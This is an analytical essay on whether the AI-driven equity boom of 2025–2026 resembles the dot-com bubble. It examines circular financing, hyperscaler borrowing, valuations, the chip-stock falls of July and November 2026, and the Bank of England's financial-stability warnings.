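People who think the comparison with 2000 is misleading usually point first to profits. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the highly valued companies of the AI boom actually had earnings. The evidence since then has mostly supported him. Samsung and TSMC reported excellent results even as their shares fell in July 2026.

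But one AI company's profits often come from another's spending. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described a planned $100 billion deal with OpenAI as a chance to invest in a future giant. He expected OpenAI to pay Nvidia back from future revenue and new share and debt sales, according to Fortune (2025). Huang has an obvious interest in this view, and the plan depended on investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

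Such deals can make shares look cheaper than they are. Suppose a chipmaker is worth $2.5 trillion and earns $100 billion a year, a price-to-earnings ratio of 25. If a fifth of its profit comes from customers it has financed and they stop buying, profit falls to $80 billion and the ratio at the same share price rises to about 31.

Ordinary accounting also makes profits look better during a building boom, even without circular deals. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $100 billion for chips that cost $40 billion to make, and spreads the expense evenly over five years. In the first year the chipmaker reports a profit of $60 billion and the hyperscaler an expense of $20 billion. Their combined profit rises by $40 billion, although together they have spent $40 billion and may not yet have earned anything from AI customers. The hyperscaler records the remaining $80 billion of expense over the next four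 years, whether or not AI customers bring in any revenue.

The argument from profits is therefore strong for the hyperscalers, which earn a lot from advertising, software and other businesses, but weaker for chipmakers, whose sales depend on continued construction. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the industry's profit comes from circular deals. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which suggests outsiders would struggle to produce one.

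### Debt since the 2025 comparisons

In its October 2025 analysis, the Bank of England noted that the boom had mainly involved shares until that year, so a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily cause severe financial trouble. This argument was good at the time but has weakened as companies have borrowed more.

The hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Bank of England's July report. Their sales of investment-grade bonds, which have relatively high credit ratings, were comparable to the British government's bond sales over the same months. Barclays expected them to raise $240 billion from such bonds in 2026, while the six biggest American banks together typically issue $150–170 billion of senior debt a year. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

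Most hyperscalers still had low debt ratios and credit ratings of AA- or better, so they were far stronger borrowers than WorldCom. Smaller data-centre companies such as CoreWeave more closely resembled the borrowers in the telecoms bust.

### Lower prices relative to expected profits

The forward price-earnings ratio is the best numerical evidence against the comparison with 2000. In early October 2025 the median AI share traded at 31 times expected earnings and the median S&P 500 share at 19, according to Bank of England staff. The FPC's figure for the S&P 500 is higher, at 25, probably because a median gives no extra weight to the largest and most expensive companies.

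If the share price stays the same, a company trading at 31 times earnings reaches a ratio of 19 once its earnings have grown by 63%. That takes five years of growth at about 10% a year, so AI shares needed optimistic forecasts to come true. The Nasdaq's ratio in March 2000 was 189.7, and reaching 19 would have taken a tenfold rise in earnings, or growth of 58% a year for five years, which was extremely unlikely. The comparison is rough because the 2000 ratio uses past earnings and the 2025 ratio uses expected earnings, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

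Bank of Italy staff, whose work the analysis cites, found that AI companies' valuations were justifiable if the companies grew as forecast. But people who think AI shares are too expensive usually doubt those forecasts. The same doubt applies to the fall in the S&P 500's forward ratio by September 2026.

Bank of England staff accepted that valuations at the time could prove too low if AI became as powerful as some experts expected, and they named Leopold Aschenbrenner as one of those experts. Nine months later, margin calls forced Aschenbrenner's hedge fund to sell. Investors who borrow too much can be forced to sell at a heavy loss even if they are right about a technology.

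### A fall the market absorbed

The last argument against the comparison is that the July fall did little lasting damage. The S&P 500 and the Dow were at record highs by 4 August, helped by company results and falling oil prices, according to *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), a German market report. In November the Bank of England concluded that spillovers between markets since July had been limited.

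The wider market also seemed to withstand the first stage of the dot-com collapse. On 1 September 2000 the S&P 500 closed within 0.5% of its record, although the Nasdaq Composite had lost 37% that spring and was still well below its peak. Investors had moved into other sectors, much as they did in July 2026. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value over the next two years.

A quick recovery can also make the next fall worse. Investors who bought during the falls of January and April 2025 soon made money, and those who borrowed to do so made more. Share prices dropped again when war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, but the Bank of England noted that this drop also "quickly reversed". By June hedge funds were borrowing much more to buy shares, and in late July individuals put a record sum into chip funds.

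This fits the economist Hyman Minsky's theory that calm periods encourage borrowing that eventually ends the calm. It doesn't prove the theory, because rising prices also tend to increase borrowing by making investors' collateral more valuable. But it is a good reason not to count each recovery as evidence of safety.

### What a short fall can show about the next one

The July fall shows that chip shares can drop by at least about 28% without bad news about profits. Banks got through that fall and the forced sales by a large hedge fund without serious trouble. This is useful evidence of how they would cope with another fall of similar size, but not with one twice as large, which could use up the margin on many loans.

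The PHLX index of chip shares had six bear markets (falls of 20% or more) in the ten years to July 2026, and none became a collapse on the scale of the dot-com crash. That is somewhat reassuring, but all six happened during a long boom in demand for chips, so they are a poor guide to what happens when such a boom ends.

A rebound does not show that the worst is over either. Elfenbein (2015) recalled in *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* that the index lost 33% in ten sessions in the spring of 2000, and that many investors thought the worst had passed when it partly recovered after May. The Nasdaq Composite rose 35% from its May low to its July high, regaining nearly 60% of the points it had lost, and then fell 74%. By comparison, the PHLX index had risen 21% from its low by 25 September 2026, regaining about half its loss. Large daily gains are no better a sign, since ten of the Nasdaq Composite's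 20 largest came during the dot-com collapse.

The reason shares recovered from earlier falls is a better guide than how quickly they recovered. The tariff fall reversed because the government suspended most of the policy that had caused it. The DeepSeek fall reversed while the hyperscalers kept spending, as they also did through July 2026. If the hyperscalers cut their budgets because customers were not paying enough for AI, the government could not reverse the fall by suspending a policy, and chipmakers would lose the orders that had supported their shares through both earlier falls.

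## Did the market swings of November 2026 bear out the Bank's judgement?

The November swings bore out the Bank's judgement on the main point, because AI shares fell further than in July. The PHLX chip index lost 36% between 6 October and 20 November, compared with 28% to 29% in the summer, and this time the S&P 500 also lost more than 10%. The losses on shares did not spread to government bonds and credit, which was the Bank's larger worry, but the autumn was only a mild test of that risk.

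### From the September meeting to early December

Chip shares kept rising for a week and a half after the FPC met. The PHLX index closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October, still about 10% below its June record, then fell for eight sessions in a row and lost 15.7%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October and was only 1.6% lower on the 19th. Until then, the autumn looked much like July, with heavy losses in chip shares and small ones elsewhere.

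On 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, the chip index fell 12.25%. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the selling to fears that the victorious Democrats would slow data centre construction.

The worst week ended on Friday 20 November. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 10%, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026), and the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value. The PHLX index fell 17% that week to close at 8,408.59, nearly 20% below its July low.

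On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, after Huang had lost the job over a scandal earlier in the month. The PHLX index jumped 14.03%, then dropped 7.88% on Tuesday. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, found only two other reversals as sharp since 1994, in March 2020 and April 2025. National Business Daily reported that the index fell to about 8,272 during trading on Wednesday, its lowest since April, before recovering.

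The American market had its best week in more than a year, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported on the same day that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008. Both descriptions are fair because a very good week followed a terrible one.

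The rebound was partial and didn't last long in chip shares. The PHLX index closed just above 10,000 on 3 December and fell 6.4% the next day to 9,362.48.

### How the autumn fall compares with July's

| Index | July fall | Autumn fall | Rise from the 20 November close to 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −28% to −29% | −36% | +11% |
| Nasdaq Composite | roughly −6% to −10% | at least −10% | +7% |
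| S&P 500 | about −3% | more than −10% | +6% |

The Nasdaq Composite's autumn figure is a minimum because it covers only the week to 20 November and omits earlier losses, including those of 5 November.

The chip index also fell more on its worst days in November than on any day in July. By Ehsan's count, 5, 20 and 24 November were three of its four worst sessions of 2026, and the fourth was in early June.

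Measuring the autumn fall from 6 October treats it as separate from July's. That suits the S&P 500, which had returned to record highs in between, but not chip shares. By 6 October the PHLX index had regained only about two-thirds of the points it lost in the summer, and it then fell well below its July low. An investor who bought at the June record and held on was down 43% by 20 November. In hindsight, the summer recovery in chip shares looks like a rally within a longer decline, as the Nasdaq's did in the summer of 2000.

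The index was still 32% above its end-2025 level on 4 December. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) compares the falls with the autumn of 2008, when the index last lost more than 10% in each of two consecutive months. Only the price falls are similar, since banks were failing in 2008 but not in 2026.

The losses also fell on different companies. Nvidia's shares had risen slightly in the first weeks of the summer sell-off, but they lost 25% in November, their worst month since April 2022. Nvidia's weight in the market helps to explain why the S&P 500 fell so much more this time. South Korean shares, which were hit hardest in July, fell less than American chip shares in the week to 20 November, when the KOSPI lost about 8%. South Korea still prepared its market stabilisation fund.

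### Was it really about AI profits?

The Bank had warned about prices that depended on uncertain future profits. The news in November was more specific: an election, a scandal at one company, questions from the American markets regulator about Nvidia's accounting, and new limits on chip exports. If those events explain the whole fall, the fall is little evidence for or against the Bank's reasoning.

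The elections and the scandal probably don't explain the chip index's fall from 6 October, because more than half of it had happened by the end of that month, before either event. Trouble at Nvidia ought also to help AMD, which sells rival chips, yet AMD's shares fell 13.3% on 20 November, almost as much as Nvidia's 13.8%, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Investors seem to have marked down the whole business of supplying AI data centres, as the Bank had said might happen when so many companies depend on the same few customers.

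Investors did make some distinctions, however. Broadcom lost 12.1% on 20 November but finished the month down less than 1%.

Reported profits and sales can't explain the fall. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). As in July, investors sold while the industry's sales were still growing fast.

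The first real disappointment over AI revenue came on 4 December, when media reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Shares in AMD and Broadcom each fell about 8% that day, and Oracle, which sells computing power to OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

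This is the best evidence of the autumn for the Bank's view of share prices, because one developer's flat sales hurt the shares of companies several steps removed from it. But other news may also have pushed shares down. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Nvidia missed the deadline for filing its quarterly report that day. New data also showed that American employers had cut jobs in November.

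### Bailey's lecture in Zurich

Bailey spoke at the University of Zurich on 9 November, between the two worst days of the month. His lecture was mainly about the independence of central banks, but he also set out four ways in which the AI boom could disappoint investors.

Two of the possibilities concerned returns. Investors could overestimate how much AI will earn, even if it is useful, or they could be right about the amount but wrong about when it will come. Bailey gave electricity as an example of a slow return, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). The third possibility was that investors were pricing competing companies as though all of them would win, and Bailey mentioned Netscape in this context, as he had in October.

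The fourth was a loss of public trust in AI, which he thought could lower asset prices until companies and governments dealt with its causes. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science".

Of the four, public trust best fits the fall on 5 November. Voters had just elected candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction, and slower construction could reduce chipmakers' sales however well the technology worked. But the lecture came four days after the fall, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a successful prediction.

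### What the Bank said on 26 November

The Bank published its second Financial Stability Report of the year six days after the market's low. It pointed to the repeated swings in expected AI earnings and said some hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by reducing their borrowing. It said the effect on other markets had been limited.

It also judged that share valuations were still high on some measures despite the recent falls, and that they depended heavily on technology companies earning what investors expected from AI, according to the Hong Kong site Now Finance. The same month, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly called the earnings expectations behind AI companies' valuations "very ambitious" and said circular financing made the underlying demand hard to gauge.

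The agreement between two central banks is only modest support for the Bank's judgement, because they look at much the same data. Some analysts disagreed about individual companies. On 23 November, for example, Morningstar listed TSMC and Applied Materials as significantly undervalued. Lower prices don't settle whether the Bank was right, because the Bank doubted the earnings forecasts themselves.

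### The $305 billion and the $4 trillion

The Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount. The figure is smaller than the $450 billion reported in September because it covers only bonds sold by hyperscalers.

If the hyperscalers sold these bonds at an even pace through the year, they would have issued a little over $200 billion by early September. More than half of the $450 billion would then have come from other companies or other kinds of debt. The Bank said adding the bonds of chipmakers and data-centre operators would take the industry's borrowing above that of the governments of several large countries, including Britain.

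The $4 trillion figure is different again. It is the Bank's estimate of everything the hyperscalers owe or have promised to pay, including commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts. (That it matches the market value lost in the week to 20 November is a coincidence.)

Suppose a hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years at $1 billion a year, starting when the building is finished. A separate company borrows $10 billion to build it, and lenders accept the risk because of the hyperscaler's promise. Until the lease begins, the hyperscaler's accounts may show no debt for the project, even though the hyperscaler has committed to $15 billion of rent. Other commitments include guaranteeing another company's loan and agreeing to buy equipment.

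The $4 trillion is not equivalent to $4 trillion of debt, because a company that pays rent gets the use of a building and some guarantees will never cost anything. But the commitments are hard to cancel. In a downturn they would keep money flowing to builders and suppliers for a while, but would add to the losses of a hyperscaler whose AI revenue had fallen short. The Bank thought the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of that revenue. It also said that the use of separate companies made it harder to judge whether the hyperscalers could meet them.

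### Which parts of the warning the autumn supports

The Bank was right that a sharper correction than July's was possible. Within two months, AI shares had fallen further than in July, with larger daily falls and more damage to the wider market. This is evidence against the view that the July fall had already removed the danger. It doesn't show that the Bank knew such a fall was likely, since the Bank never said it was.

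The events of the autumn also support the point about borrowing, though less firmly. The Bank's statement about hedge funds agrees with Hedgeweek's report that in five trading days the funds had unwound nearly two years of net purchases of AI shares. The sharp swings of 23 and 24 November also fit the way leveraged funds trade. But the Bank was in effect assessing its own warning, and it did not estimate how much hedge fund selling had added to the fall.

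The September argument was weakest on the risk of several markets failing together. When the S&P 500 lost 3.7% on 20 November, most shares outside technology rose. The yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped from 5.04% to 4.93% as investors bought bonds, and it fell again on 4 December. In Britain, the Bank of England found that the gap between buying and selling prices for gilts had stayed within its normal range. Bonds cushioned the losses on shares, whereas the Bank had feared they would add to them.

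The Bank answered that a more severe shock could still force investors who had lost money on shares to sell government bonds. That may be true, but November's market swings are mild evidence that the markets were not already linked closely enough for a large fall in one to bring down the others.

### What the autumn did not test

Lenders never refused the large AI companies enough money to visibly affect their plans. Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history on 19 November, in the middle of the worst week. Its shares fell 9.1% the next day but stayed above the $83 sale price. Smaller companies were already finding it harder to raise funds, according to the Reuters story on the midterms, and trouble with AI debt would probably start with them.

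British banks did not face a serious test either. The S&P 500 fell about a quarter as much as the 45% in the Bank's July scenario, and much of the rebound came within a week, so surviving the fall does not show whether a bank would survive the scenario.

### What would have counted against the Bank

The Bank's warning gave no date, so calm markets in October and November would not have refuted it. Events could more easily have contradicted the separate parts of its argument. If hedge funds had kept their borrowing steady while chip shares lost a third of their value, borrowing would look less important than the Bank had said. If chip shares had barely moved on the news of OpenAI's missed target, it would be harder to argue that their prices depended on AI revenue far in the future.

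The argument that AI shares were overvalued could still prove wrong over time. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, but its share price fell by a quarter in a month. If the company meets its sales forecast of about $130 billion for the following quarter, and its customers can pay for those chips out of what they earn from AI, the November prices were too low and the Bank was worried about the wrong shares.
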